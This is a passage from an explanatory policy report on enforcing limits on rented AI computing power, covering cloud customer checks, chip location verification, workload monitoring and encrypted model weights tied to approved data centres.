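A customer with many providers is a harder case. The rule counts sites that share work as a single pool, but a company could rent 750 H100s from each of 20 unconnected providers and have 15,000 chips. On the same assumptions as before, a single cluster of that size would perform 4.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. The scattered chips would perform fewer, because chips in a training run must constantly exchange results and the links between distant buildings are slow. If the delays raised the cost by 30%, a figure Scher and Thiergart use as an example, the same budget would buy about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. That is close to the amount used to train Llama 3.1 405B, but less than a tenth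 of the estimate for Grok 4.

Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres, but over its own fast network. When Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024, researchers had shown the technique over slower links mostly at small scale. Scher and Thiergart still expected it to work for large runs, with losses that a state would accept. They note that earlier work called this "structured training", after the financial trick of splitting a payment to stay under a reporting limit.

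Inference is even easier to split across providers than training, because separate copies of a model don't need to communicate. A company with 47 copies at each of 20 providers has 940 copies and loses almost nothing by splitting them up. Pooled counting across providers therefore matters even more for inference than for training.

No single provider can do this counting, because it doesn't know what its competitors rent out and they have good commercial reasons not to tell it. A regulator would have to keep a register. Each provider would report its rentals and the customer's ultimate parent, and the regulator would add up the rentals. The reporting threshold would have to be much lower than the licensing threshold, perhaps a few dozen chips, or a customer could split its rentals into amounts too small to report. The monthly reports in the November rule don't serve this purpose because they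 cover chip shipments, not rentals.

### How small a data centre can the regime ignore?

A register works only if it includes the data centres that matter. Scher and Thiergart ask whether inspectors should watch sites with more than 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents, and conclude that nobody can settle this with current information. They think watching the world's 50 largest data centres might be enough if things go well, but that monitoring will more likely have to cover much more, especially over time, as algorithms improve and training is spread over many sites.

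One analysis of treaties between states considers cases where the government being inspected may be the one cheating. It suggests that a state that already had the chips could probably hide a cluster of 5,000, so it recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for buildings. A commercial cloud provider is much easier to find because it has to advertise. A know-your-cloud regime could therefore reach fairly small providers without a search, but it would not affect a secret government site that rents to nobody.

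Even a data centre with 1,000 chips, a hundredth as many as one with 100,000, can hold more than 60 copies of the trillion-parameter model, which argues against exempting data centres by size. It would be better to base exemptions on what a site does, so that a small provider with no large customers and no covered models would have little to do beyond basic reporting.

### Covering models by what they can do

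Tested capability has the strongest case as the trigger for the rule on certified data centres. The reason for restricting a model to secure data centres is that it can do something dangerous, and the computing used to train it is only a rough guide to that. Scher and Thiergart, who build much of their own scheme on training compute, call it a "highly imperfect proxy for risk". A small model trained on a larger one's outputs may pick up a dangerous skill with little computing, while a huge weather model may have none. A capability trigger should also stay useful for longer, because it covers a model that can break into a power company's network whether the model took 10²⁶ operations to train or 10²³.

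A rule based on a model's capabilities depends on testing, and Scher and Thiergart describe the science of such evaluations as still in its early stages. A weak score might mean that the model lacks a skill, or that the testers failed to draw it out. Testing also comes late, because the weights of a finished model are already in a data centre that may be insecure. One answer is to use training compute as a provisional trigger. A run above a set threshold would have to take place in a certified data centre, and the model would stay there until tests showed that it could safely leave.

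A cloud provider can't do the testing from its billing records, which list chips, hours, storage and network traffic. If two customers each rented 16 H100s for a month, one to run a model that writes working cyberattacks and the other to run a translation model of the same size, their bills could be identical. To tell the customers apart, the provider would have to inspect their software or put questions to their models, and many customers rent on the understanding that it won't. If they use confidential computing, the provider can't look at what they are running.

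So the developer or a government body has to test models, and the regulator has to tell providers which ones are covered. Providers then need a way to recognise a listed model. Scher and Thiergart describe a method that uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. Testers would evaluate the model there, and the hardware would later confirm that the deployed weights are the ones they tested. Scher and Thiergart caution that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

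This would suit the US developer in Malaysia, which wants its weights protected and has little reason to lie about which model it is running. It would do much less to stop a Chinese company running its own untested model, or a thief who calls a stolen model by another name. The regime would still depend on limits on rented computing power to deal with them. It also would not help with an open-weight model, since anyone may already have a copy.

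The list would also have to deal with altered copies. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the new file no longer matches the one that was tested, even if it keeps nearly all of the original's abilities. A regulator could close this loophole by treating every model derived from a listed one as covered until a new test clears it. But a popular model can have thousands of customised versions, and most of them will be no more dangerous than the original.

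## Checking who the customer is

Under the November 2026 rule, a Malaysian data centre operator can rent 1,000 H100s to a local bank but needs a US licence to rent them to a Beijing firm. The operator therefore has to tell the two apart, even when the Beijing firm signs the contract through a Singaporean subsidiary. The fullest plan for doing so is still Janet Egan and Lennart Heim's 2023 proposal, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*.

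### Why renting gives more control than selling

When Egan and Heim wrote, US cloud providers had no duty to verify who was renting their AI chips, and some members of Congress wanted to ban Chinese access. Egan and Heim opposed a ban because they thought it would cost US providers business while China built its own capacity or rented elsewhere. They proposed that providers check their largest customers, report the risky ones to the government, and refuse to rent large amounts of computing power to companies on the Entity List.

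They preferred to control rentals because a provider can cut off a customer, while a government can't recall an exported chip. Someone could also gather chips from many harmless-looking sales into one large cluster. In a comment to BIS, Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, compared sold and rented chips:

| What a government wants to control | Sold chips | Rented chips |
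|---|---|---|
| Country | Only the first destination | The provider can block customers by location |
| User | Only the first buyer | The provider can keep checking identity during the contract |
| Use | No control after the sale | The provider sees how much computing a customer uses, which suggests the size of the project |
| Later changes of policy | No effect on exported chips | The provider can limit or stop access at any time |

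The comparison makes renting look slightly better than it is. Cutting off a customer stops its future work, but a customer that has finished training a model can download the weights and keep them. The provider also has to notice the problem in time.

Egan and Heim's comment supported a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, which they estimated would cost at least $350 million on rented H100s. They expected very few companies to reach it, so the checks would impose little burden overall. That reassurance no longer holds, because the November rule starts at about 758 H100s, which would need more than ten years to perform that many operations. The checks now have to work for much more ordinary customers than the handful of AI developers they were meant for.

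### The check, step by step

Suppose a new customer asks the Malaysian neocloud for a large cluster. Compliance staff would start with identity documents. Egan and Heim suggest proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number and the names of directors and senior managers, which staff would compare with government registers. This catches invented companies but misses a real company that exists only to rent chips for someone else, because its papers are genuine.

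The staff then trace the owners. Egan and Heim take their definition of a "beneficial owner" from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit. The term covers anyone who substantially controls a company or owns at least 25% of it.

A customer can avoid a fixed ownership threshold by dividing its shares among, say, five friendly owners with 20% each. One answer is to add their stakes together, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) did in a rule on companies at least half owned by firms on the Entity List. BIS suspended the rule in November 2025, and PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* lists a later notice extending the suspension. According to Kharon, a company that sells compliance data, BIS also warned that a significant minority stake or shared leadership was a reason to investigate further.

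Next, the customer says what it wants the chips for. The neocloud's sales engineers can judge the answer best, because they know what hardware the customer ordered. If a customer says it will run a chatbot but orders thousands of tightly connected chips, the engineers should ask why, since that arrangement suits training better. But a customer with a believable story will usually pass, because the neocloud can't easily verify the story.

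The provider also has to ask about the customer's customers, since many companies that rent chips sublet them. Under the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, US providers would have been responsible for their foreign resellers' checks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers* (2024) explains that a "foreign reseller" meant a foreign person with a formal business relationship to resell the provider's service. A customer that sublet its chips without telling the provider would apparently have fallen outside that definition. When this step fails, it is usually because the provider approves the reseller and never learns who its tenants are.

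Checks have to continue after the contract starts. Heim and Egan suggest automatic warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold. With BIS's threshold, the second warning would come at about 600 H100s. Billing staff can handle these warnings, but compliance staff also need to repeat the ownership check. Otherwise a Singaporean start-up could pass the check in January, sell itself to a Chinese group in June and keep using the chips.

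The provider keeps a record of what it supplied and whom it refused. Refusals are worth recording because the same customer may try another provider. If the provider records only that someone "completed" the check, without a share register or other evidence, an investigator can't tell whether anyone actually did it.

Under Egan and Heim's scheme, providers would report customers who fit a high-risk profile to a new unit in the Commerce Department. Warning signs would include money from an unclear source, close ties to a country of concern, and requests for much more computing than today's leading models need. Providers would also compare names with sanctions lists and the Entity List, but these contain only companies the government has chosen to add. According to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*, Washington held off listing more than 100 companies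 it had flagged as security risks, including the AI developer DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. A provider that checked only the list would not have flagged them.

Finally, the provider must be willing to refuse service. Heim and Egan would have it cut off a customer that reached the threshold without completing the check. The provider would then lose the rent, so it has a reason to keep granting extra time for missing paperwork. A regulator would have to look for such delays and punish them.

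### What sellers and data centres must now ask

Egan and Heim wanted the government to regulate cloud providers directly, but the November rule works mainly through the companies that sell chips to those providers. National Law Review (2026) describes this as due diligence "two layers deep", because a seller must also know its buyer's customers.

In practice, the seller sends questions to the data centre, which passes them on to its tenants. The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) suggests asking who signs the contract and who ultimately benefits from the computing, because these may be different companies. It also suggests asking whether an intermediary is training models for a company from a restricted country, and whether the use of the chips has changed since they were installed.

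Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that a refusal or inability to answer counts as a warning sign. A single tenant that won't say who owns it can trigger BIS's presumption against the seller, unless the seller resolves the doubt, perhaps with independent ownership records. The tenant's silence doesn't prove anything about it, but a data centre that protects one secretive customer could lose its supply of chips.

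The presumption is much less useful against a data centre that answers falsely, because a seller that wants the order may find tidy but false paperwork sufficient. The pressure also weakens once a data centre has all the chips it needs, although it must still get a licence itself.

It is not entirely clear which owners trigger the licence requirement. The requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, but the checks must cover ownership or control by any "persons" in a restricted country. That would include an individual in Shenzhen who personally owns a Singapore company. Jones Day reads the licence requirement itself as covering companies owned or controlled by such individuals. BIS could settle this in the final rule. Until then, a cautious provider would ask BIS before renting a large cluster to such a company.

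BIS's January 2026 policy on chip sales to China requires even Chinese buyers to use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026). A US regulator would struggle to inspect the results.

### One order from Singapore

Suppose a Singapore company wants to rent 2,000 H100s from the Malaysian neocloud. The Singapore company belongs to a holding company in Singapore, which belongs to another in the British Virgin Islands, which belongs to a technology group in Wuhan. The Singapore company plans to use 1,000 of the chips and rent the rest to its own customers.

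The order comes to about 31.6 million TPP, more than two and a half times BIS's threshold. The company's Singapore address doesn't help it, because its ultimate parent is in China. After BIS restated the ultimate-parent test for chip exports in May 2026, Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advised exporters to trace the ultimate beneficial owners.

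If the company answers every question honestly, the neocloud learns the following:

| Question | Answer | Finds the Chinese parent? | Finds the resale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is your company registered? | Singapore | No | No |
| Who holds your shares? | A Singapore holding company | No | No |
| Who owns each company above you, up to the top? | The Wuhan group | Yes | No |
| What are the chips for? | AI services for business customers | No | Perhaps |
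| Who else will use them? | A list of the company's tenants | No | Yes |
| How many chips did you use this month? | 2,000 | No | No |

The neocloud would miss the parent if it stopped at the first holding company. Once it finds the Wuhan group, it probably has to count all 2,000 chips, because it is providing all of them to the Singapore company.

If a Singaporean family owned the company instead, but a Beijing firm rented the 1,000 chips the company sublets, the ownership check would find no problem. Only the question about other users would show that the Beijing firm is getting about 15.8 million TPP, which is above the threshold by itself.

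The company could also lie and say that a Singaporean businessman owns the second holding company. The share register might list him as the owner even if he secretly holds the shares for the Wuhan group. The neocloud would then need indirect evidence. Egan and Heim suggest looking at where the company's money comes from, where its users connect from, and whether large amounts of data flow to a country of concern. The company's claim would look doubtful if the Wuhan group paid the bills or its engineers logged in from Wuhan. But a careful group could route payments and connections through third countries, and the neocloud might never find out.

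### Shenzhen University and Megaspeed

In August 2024, Reuters reported that Shenzhen University had paid for access to restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. Its reporters had reviewed more than 50 Chinese procurement documents (story carried in the Taipei Times, 2024). A document from March 2024 showed that the university spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon Web Services account with access to servers using A100 and H100 chips. It bought the account through a Chinese intermediary, Yunda Technology.

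The documents show the purchase, but not what the university ran or how much computing it used. Reuters noted that providing such access did not break US rules at the time. Amazon said it complied with all applicable US laws, while the university and Yunda did not respond.

Procurement documents can also mislead. Reuters' *List of Chinese entities who have turned to the cloud* includes a vocational college in Fujian whose tender described access to clusters of more than 4,000 A100s. Amazon replied that most of the small contract was for skills training, and that the cloud part used no restricted chips.

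The Shenzhen purchase was tiny by the standards of AI development. At the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assumed for an H100 in 2023, $28,000 would rent one eight-chip server for about a month. Such a server has about 1% of the computing power in BIS's threshold, so even a perfect check of large customers would not have covered the purchase. A provider that did check would have had to ask Yunda whom it was buying for, because the university would not have appeared in Yunda's identity papers.

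A larger rental in the same documents shows the weakness of checking customers against lists. In March 2024, an institute of the University of Science and Technology of China sought to rent 500 servers with eight A100s each, or about 20 million TPP in total. A supplier won the contract in April, though Reuters could not identify the cloud provider behind it. The Commerce Department did not add the university to the Entity List until May, so a name check when the institute placed its order would not have flagged it.

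Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is a much bigger and less settled case. The Commerce Department added it and six related companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* cites Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. Bloomberg described the company as a spin-off of a Chinese gaming business.

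US authorities suspect that Megaspeed diverted chips to China, but that remains an allegation. The government said it listed the company because of the risk that advanced chips could reach unauthorised users, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* points out that a listing is a trade measure and does not prove a crime. Megaspeed says it follows US export controls and has hired a law firm to review its compliance. The Commerce Department also listed an Alibaba subsidiary that had a financial arrangement with one of Megaspeed's Malaysian companies. Alibaba calls the subsidiary's listing a mistake and says the subsidiary never diverted restricted chips. Investigations in the United States and Singapore are still open.

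The dates are less disputed. US authorities opened their investigation in 2024, and the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list the next month, but the government only added it to the Entity List 17 months later. Until then, a seller that relied on that public list would have had no warning. The Business Times reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has asked whether Nvidia itself knew its client and made a serious effort to avoid selling to "pass-through shell companies".

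Experts also disagree about what the listing achieves. Chris McGuire, a former US official, argues that it does little to stop Megaspeed buying Nvidia chips, because most are made in Taiwan and the department left out a designation that covers more foreign-made goods. But the Tom's Hardware article *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says a separate worldwide rule already covers these chips. The listing probably matters, because it adds a presumption that BIS will refuse a licence.

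### What banks have learned

Banks have made similar checks for decades, and their experience suggests that a legal duty achieves little without enforcement. Egan and Heim report that US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, reporting rose sharply, but customers also became more evasive.

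Shell companies have remained a problem despite these checks. FinCEN responded by requiring companies registered in the United States to report the people who control them, starting in January 2024. Egan and Heim hoped this would help cloud providers too. It would do little to help the neocloud check its Singaporean customer, whose owners are all abroad. The neocloud would depend on registers in Singapore and the British Virgin Islands and on the company's own documents.

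It is harder to say how much crime the checks prevent. Egan and Heim give no estimate, and the rise in reports after 1985 does not answer the question, since a bank can file many reports without catching a launderer. They do cite an estimate that financial crime compliance cost $56.7 billion in the United States and Canada in 2022. They expected cloud checks to cost far less because there would be so few large customers, but justifying the checks still requires evidence that they work. A regulator could gather some by sending test customers with hidden owners to cloud providers and counting how many are accepted.

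Cloud providers have some advantages over banks. A customer that wants thousands of chips usually has to negotiate with the provider's staff, which gives the staff time to investigate. Because there are so few large customers, government officials could also make their own enquiries and spot checks, as Egan and Heim suggest. But banks can draw on an international network of 166 financial intelligence units, while the cloud industry has no comparable system for sharing warnings.

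### Privacy and billing data

Cloud companies sell privacy as part of their service, and AI developers have valuable models to protect. Egan and Heim expected the industry to react strongly if a know-your-customer scheme forced providers to look inside customers' work, and compared this to the FBI's 2016 dispute with Apple.

They reply that providers can use their billing records. A provider also knows how the chips are connected, because the customer usually specifies that in the order. The provider can therefore calculate the maximum amount of computing the customer could do, without reading any code or data.

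Invoices work well for checking the chip threshold, since the neocloud can count 758 H100s from an invoice. They are less useful for checking the customer's stated purpose, since very different work can produce the same invoice.

Even with billing data, checking identity intrudes on customers' privacy. Egan and Heim's list includes owners' home addresses, dates of birth and government identification numbers, which the provider would have to store securely. A reseller may also worry that the neocloud will use the reseller's customer list to take its customers. An independent auditor could help by reading the list and telling the neocloud only how much computing goes to restricted-country companies.

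Privacy is harder still to protect when providers try to catch a customer that splits its order among them, because they would have to share information with competitors. US competition law may also restrict this sharing. For customers close to the threshold, Heim and Egan suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two providers find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. To catch subsidiaries with different names, the providers would have to compare ultimate parent companies, and a customer that gave each provider a different false owner would still escape.

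## Checking where the chips are and what runs on them

Once the Malaysian neocloud has checked its customers, a regulator still needs to know whether the company's chips are in the building it named, what they are running, and whether the US developer's model could also run somewhere else. Each question needs its own evidence, because timing a signal can show that a chip is near Singapore, but not what it is doing. Power readings may suggest that the chip is training a model, though they don't identify whose model it is. Encryption can tie a copy of the weights to particular machines without showing where those machines are.

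### Inspections and serial numbers

The simplest way to check a chip's location is to inspect it in person. An inspector takes the seller's list of serial numbers, picks some at random and asks the neocloud to produce those chips. Suppose 100 of the neocloud's 2,000 H100s have gone to China. An inspector who checks 50 serial numbers has about a 92% chance of picking at least one missing chip. If only 20 are missing, the chance falls to about 40%.

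A visit only shows where the chips were that day. The regulator also needs a record that follows each chip through repair, resale and scrapping, or the neocloud can explain any missing chip by saying it broke. *Part III* of a series on security hardware for AI chips (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes an international registry of chip factories, AI chips and data centres, so that inspectors could follow chips from the factory onward.

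Printed serial numbers are easy to fake because someone can stick a real chip's label on a dud. A secret key that the manufacturer builds into the chip is a safer way to identify it. The same key makes it possible to check the chip's location remotely.

### Timing a signal

A reference server in Singapore sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply.

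Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond (ms). If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply after 5 ms, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 500 km of Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, a round trip of 5,200 km, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 26 ms over fibre.

Someone faking a chip's location can delay its reply but can't make the signal travel faster than light. A quick reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one proves very little, because a busy network or an indirect cable route may have caused the delay. Every millisecond the chip spends signing the number also adds 100 km to the radius within which it could be located.

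A 500 km circle around Singapore takes in Singapore, Kuala Lumpur and part of Indonesia, so the test can't show that a chip is in Malaysia. This matters because the November 2026 rule requires separate licences for all three countries. The test is much better at ruling out China. Even Sanya, in China's far south, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply in 10 ms would exclude every large Chinese city. More reference servers would narrow the area.

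Microwave and satellite links carry signals faster than fibre, at close to 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious regulator would use that figure. A 5 ms reply would then put the chip within 750 km, while a chip in Shenzhen would take at least 17 ms to reply, so the two would still be easy to tell apart.

The secret key is the weak point. If someone extracts it from a chip in Shenzhen, a cheap computer in Malaysia can sign replies on the chip's behalf, and the response times will be consistent with a chip in Malaysia. A chip that is switched off sends no reply, so the regulator has to decide how long a chip may go without replying before an inspector visits.

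### What Nvidia and Congress would require

Nvidia already has similar software, Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in December 2025, mainly as a tool for managing data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes software from the same month, installed by customers, that estimates where chips are from network delays and hardware readings. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, a Vietnamese news report, a certificate built into each chip signs these readings before they go to Nvidia's verification server. The system does not use satellite positioning. Neither report gives a margin of error, so it is unclear whether the software can distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in Singapore.

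In November 2026 Nvidia began to make the tool compulsory. Early that month, Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official partners, which get preferred access to chips. On 30 November, the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face questions from lawmakers, Nvidia announced a wider requirement for neoclouds outside the United States, which applies to "some" of them according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia also said the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that the company would check customers' sites after delivery.

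News reports differ on who verifies the chips. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling* reports that customers use Nvidia's verification software to check their own chips for Commerce Department audits, while TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia verifies them. The difference matters because a customer that has secretly sold its chips has a reason to switch the software off. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every user, and TechRadar reports that Nvidia has announced no penalties for customers who don't comply. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

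The Chip Security Act, which is reportedly part of the agreed defence bill, would make location checks a legal requirement. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays MIT Technology Review's description of the draft, which allows for facility inspections, written assurances from companies, or signals from the chips themselves. The strictest version would require a chip to signal its location when it comes online. Eastland reports that negotiators made minimal changes to the bills, so these options have probably survived.

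A regulator would learn little new from written assurances alone, because a smuggler can sign one as easily as an honest company can. It would learn much more from signals sent by the chips.

The chip industry disputes whether this is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. But Nvidia requires customers to use location checks, so it can hardly argue that they are infeasible. It is less clear whether the checks would still work if a determined smuggler tampered with the hardware.

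The Chinese start-up INF Tech reportedly used Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre over the network. Even a perfect location check would have missed this, because the wrong customer can use a chip remotely while it stays where its licence says it should be. Location checks therefore can't replace customer checks, and neither shows what the chip is running.

### What a provider can tell from outside

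In 2024 Heim and colleagues set out how much a provider could work out without looking at customers' code or data:

| Data | What it can show | How easily a customer can disguise it |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records, such as the hardware ordered and hours used | The most computing the customer could have done | Very hard or impossible |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Whether the chips are busy, and whether they are working together | Possible, probably at some cost in speed |
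| Readings from inside each chip, such as memory traffic | How much computing the chips did, and what type of work it probably was | Possible, probably at some cost in speed |
| Code, training data and weights | Which model is running | Providers don't normally collect this |

In a large training run, thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data with each other in regular ways, and send little to the outside world. A chat service running on the same number of chips has more outside traffic because it receives questions and sends back answers all day. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably use these signs to tell the two apart at large scale.

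The experimental evidence is encouraging but doesn't quite test that claim. Researchers trained classifiers on more than 3,000 AI jobs from MIT's Supercloud computing cluster, and the classifiers identified with 95% accuracy which of ten model designs a job used. Other studies of high-performance computing reached similar accuracy, some from power use alone. But the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and nobody was trying to fool the classifiers.

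A 5% error rate is also a problem when most customers are honest. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs and 10 of them are undeclared training runs. A classifier that is right 95% of the time would catch nine or ten of these but also flag about 50 legitimate jobs, so about five out of six flags would be wrong.

Heim and colleagues would therefore first ask the customer what it plans to run. Software would compare the declaration with the readings, and staff would follow up where the two don't match or the result is unclear. This suits the November rule's exemption for recommender systems quite well. A Chinese retailer could declare that its Singapore cluster only ranks products, and the provider could investigate if the readings started to look like those from training a language model.

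A customer could also train a model partly at one provider and then move the unfinished weights to another, so that neither provider sees the complete run. To catch this, Heim and colleagues suggest recording the rate of computing as well as the total, since a customer that rents enough chips for a frontier run stands out even if it leaves after a month.

The more recent RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats workload classification only as a supplement to stronger methods. One method uses a network tap, which copies the data passing between chips so that a trusted computer can compare it with the declared work. Another reruns part of the declared work on trusted chips, then uses power meters to check that the declared jobs account for everything the data centre did.

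Neither method is ready. Baker and colleagues think a state could probably get round such devices, and the security features built into chips, until researchers make substantial progress. They are considering governments determined to cheat. An ordinary cloud customer has fewer ways to interfere with a provider's equipment, but a provider that helps the customer poses much the same problem as a cheating government.

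Baker and colleagues also suggest low-tech measures that could start sooner. A regulator could protect and reward whistleblowers, and interview staff separately to see whether their stories match. A technician at the Malaysian neocloud might notice a tenant's engineers logging in from Shenzhen long before any software detected it. Baker and colleagues don't claim to know how well these measures would work, which depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to their employer.

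### Why a stolen model is hard to recognise

None of these methods helps much against a thief who copies the US developer's weights and runs them on 16 rented H100s. Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for thousands of chips running for months. With only 16 chips, the thief's power use and network traffic would reveal no more than the bills. Heim and colleagues concluded that providers could not cut off a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data.

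Even a provider that could read the customer's files might not recognise a stolen model. It could compare the model's digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the weights, with a list of fingerprints of stolen models, but fine-tuning would change the fingerprint, as it would for a list of tested models. Comparing the weights themselves would be more reliable, but the developer would have to share its secret weights, or something derived from them, with every provider that might be hosting a stolen copy.

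Providers have a better chance of noticing the theft itself. The trillion-parameter model takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Running it on 758 H100s could produce 6.5 million answers a day, which come to only about 13 gigabytes of text at four bytes per token. Copying out the weights would create as much outgoing traffic as eleven weeks of answers. Providers already measure the data that leaves their clusters, so a sudden transfer of that size should stand out. A thief who sent 5 gigabytes a day could finish in 200 days, perhaps without anyone noticing.

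### Releasing the weights only to approved machines

Since it is so hard to find a stolen model, it makes sense to send out copies that are useless on the wrong machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by a security company and an AI developer, describes how. It relies on an enclave, another name for a trusted execution environment, whose memory even the machine's own operating system can't read. For the developer in Malaysia, it would work like this:

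1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the encrypted file to the Malaysian data centre. It keeps the decryption key in a separate key service.
2. The developer and the neocloud agree on the program that will run in the enclave. Both inspect its source code, and each builds the program independently to check that the finished version matches.
3. The neocloud starts the program in an enclave. The hardware computes fingerprints of the program and of the software that started it, and signs a report containing them. This is the attestation.
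4. The enclave sends the attestation to the key service, along with a one-time public key that it has just created. Anyone can use the public key to lock a message, but only the enclave can unlock it.
5. The key service checks the signature and the fingerprints. If they match the approved program, it locks the decryption key with the one-time public key and sends it back.
6. The enclave unlocks the decryption key, decrypts the weights in its protected memory and starts answering questions. The program has no function for sending out the weights.

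An administrator who copies the weights file gets only encrypted data. If he changes the program to leak the weights, its fingerprint changes and the key service does not release the key.

The key's security depends largely on where the key service runs. The most convenient place is the developer's account with the same cloud provider, but an intruder who took over that account could change the rules and give himself the key. The provider could technically do the same. The developer can avoid this by running the key service on its own machine, but it then has to build a secure service and protect the connection to Malaysia. A third option is to keep the key inside the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's standards as effectively requiring this at SL4 and SL5, the levels meant to withstand state attackers.

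The system can fail in many other ways. An enclave left in debugging mode may let an attacker watch what it does. If engineers find a flaw in an old version of the program but forget to remove that version from the approved list, an attacker can start it and exploit the flaw. Someone who steals the hardware's signing key can forge attestations. And a thief can keep the encrypted file for years, hoping that the decryption key leaks or the encryption becomes breakable.

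Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design treats the AI chip as a single device and does not cover the connections between chips, which large models rely on. The trillion-parameter model's weights and intermediate results would be spread over 16 H100s and pass through many cables. A regulator that required confidential computing would have to make sure it covered those links too.

### Tying the weights to a site

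Since attestation doesn't show where a machine is, a regulator that wanted to tie a model to certified data centres could give the key service a list of the chips installed in those centres. The key service would release a key only to a chip on the list that had recently passed a delay check. Servers that the neocloud moved elsewhere would lose the decrypted weights when they were switched off, and would have to request the key again when they restarted.

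All these parts exist in some form, though nobody appears to have shown them working together in a large data centre. The delay check would not detect a move to an uncertified hall across the road, so inspectors would still have to confirm that the listed chips are in the certified building. The arrangement also partly conflicts with the third option for the key service, because an outside service has less opportunity to withhold a key that never leaves the enclave. A regulator might have to choose between the best protection against theft and the most control over where a model runs.

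The method protects only the encrypted copies, such as the one in Malaysia. The developer probably also has an unencrypted copy from training, which anyone who steals it can run on any suitable chips. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying the unencrypted weights after encryption, or training the model inside an enclave from the start.

Confidential computing also makes it harder to check workloads. To stop anyone spying on the enclave, the AI chip has to switch off its performance counters, which are among the readings that Heim and colleagues would use to classify a job. The provider could still see billing records, power use and network traffic. Losing the counters is reasonable for a covered model, because the attestation gives better evidence of what is running than they could. But other customers could use an enclave to conceal what they are running. A regulator could let large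 customers use enclaves only if they also share an attestation that identifies the program.

### Hardware that could refuse a transfer

Confidential computing is the most mature of these tools. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell versions of it, and Nvidia's H100 supports it directly, but it is still far from routine for AI. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and research what would most improve AI security. Using confidential computing to protect weights, code and data came fourth. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which sells security services to AI developers, though RAND put the paper through independent review.

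OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest would add a standard way to state which hardware may receive a model. For now it is best seen as a draft of the rules a key service might apply.

A secure weight module would go further. It is a specialised, tamper-resistant device that would hold the weights without relying on a general-purpose server to keep them safe. It came eighth in the survey by Gekker and colleagues, who say engineers still have to design and build it, so a regulator can't require one yet.

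The most ambitious proposal, from Aarne and Petrie, is to put a "guarantee processor" next to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the device if someone tampers with it. The processor could enforce rules about what the chip does. In principle, it could block the transfer of a model's weights to any device without the same protection, so that the model could never leave the approved machines.

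Some of the components exist, including open-source designs for security chips. But Aarne and Petrie warn that commercial designs are often not secure enough for this purpose, because manufacturers rush to release new chips and buyers can't easily judge their security. Physical protection is the hardest part. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that software is correct, but they have no comparable proof for a sealed enclosure, and Aarne and Petrie think the enclosure may need a completely new design. Data centres would also keep using older chips without this protection for years.

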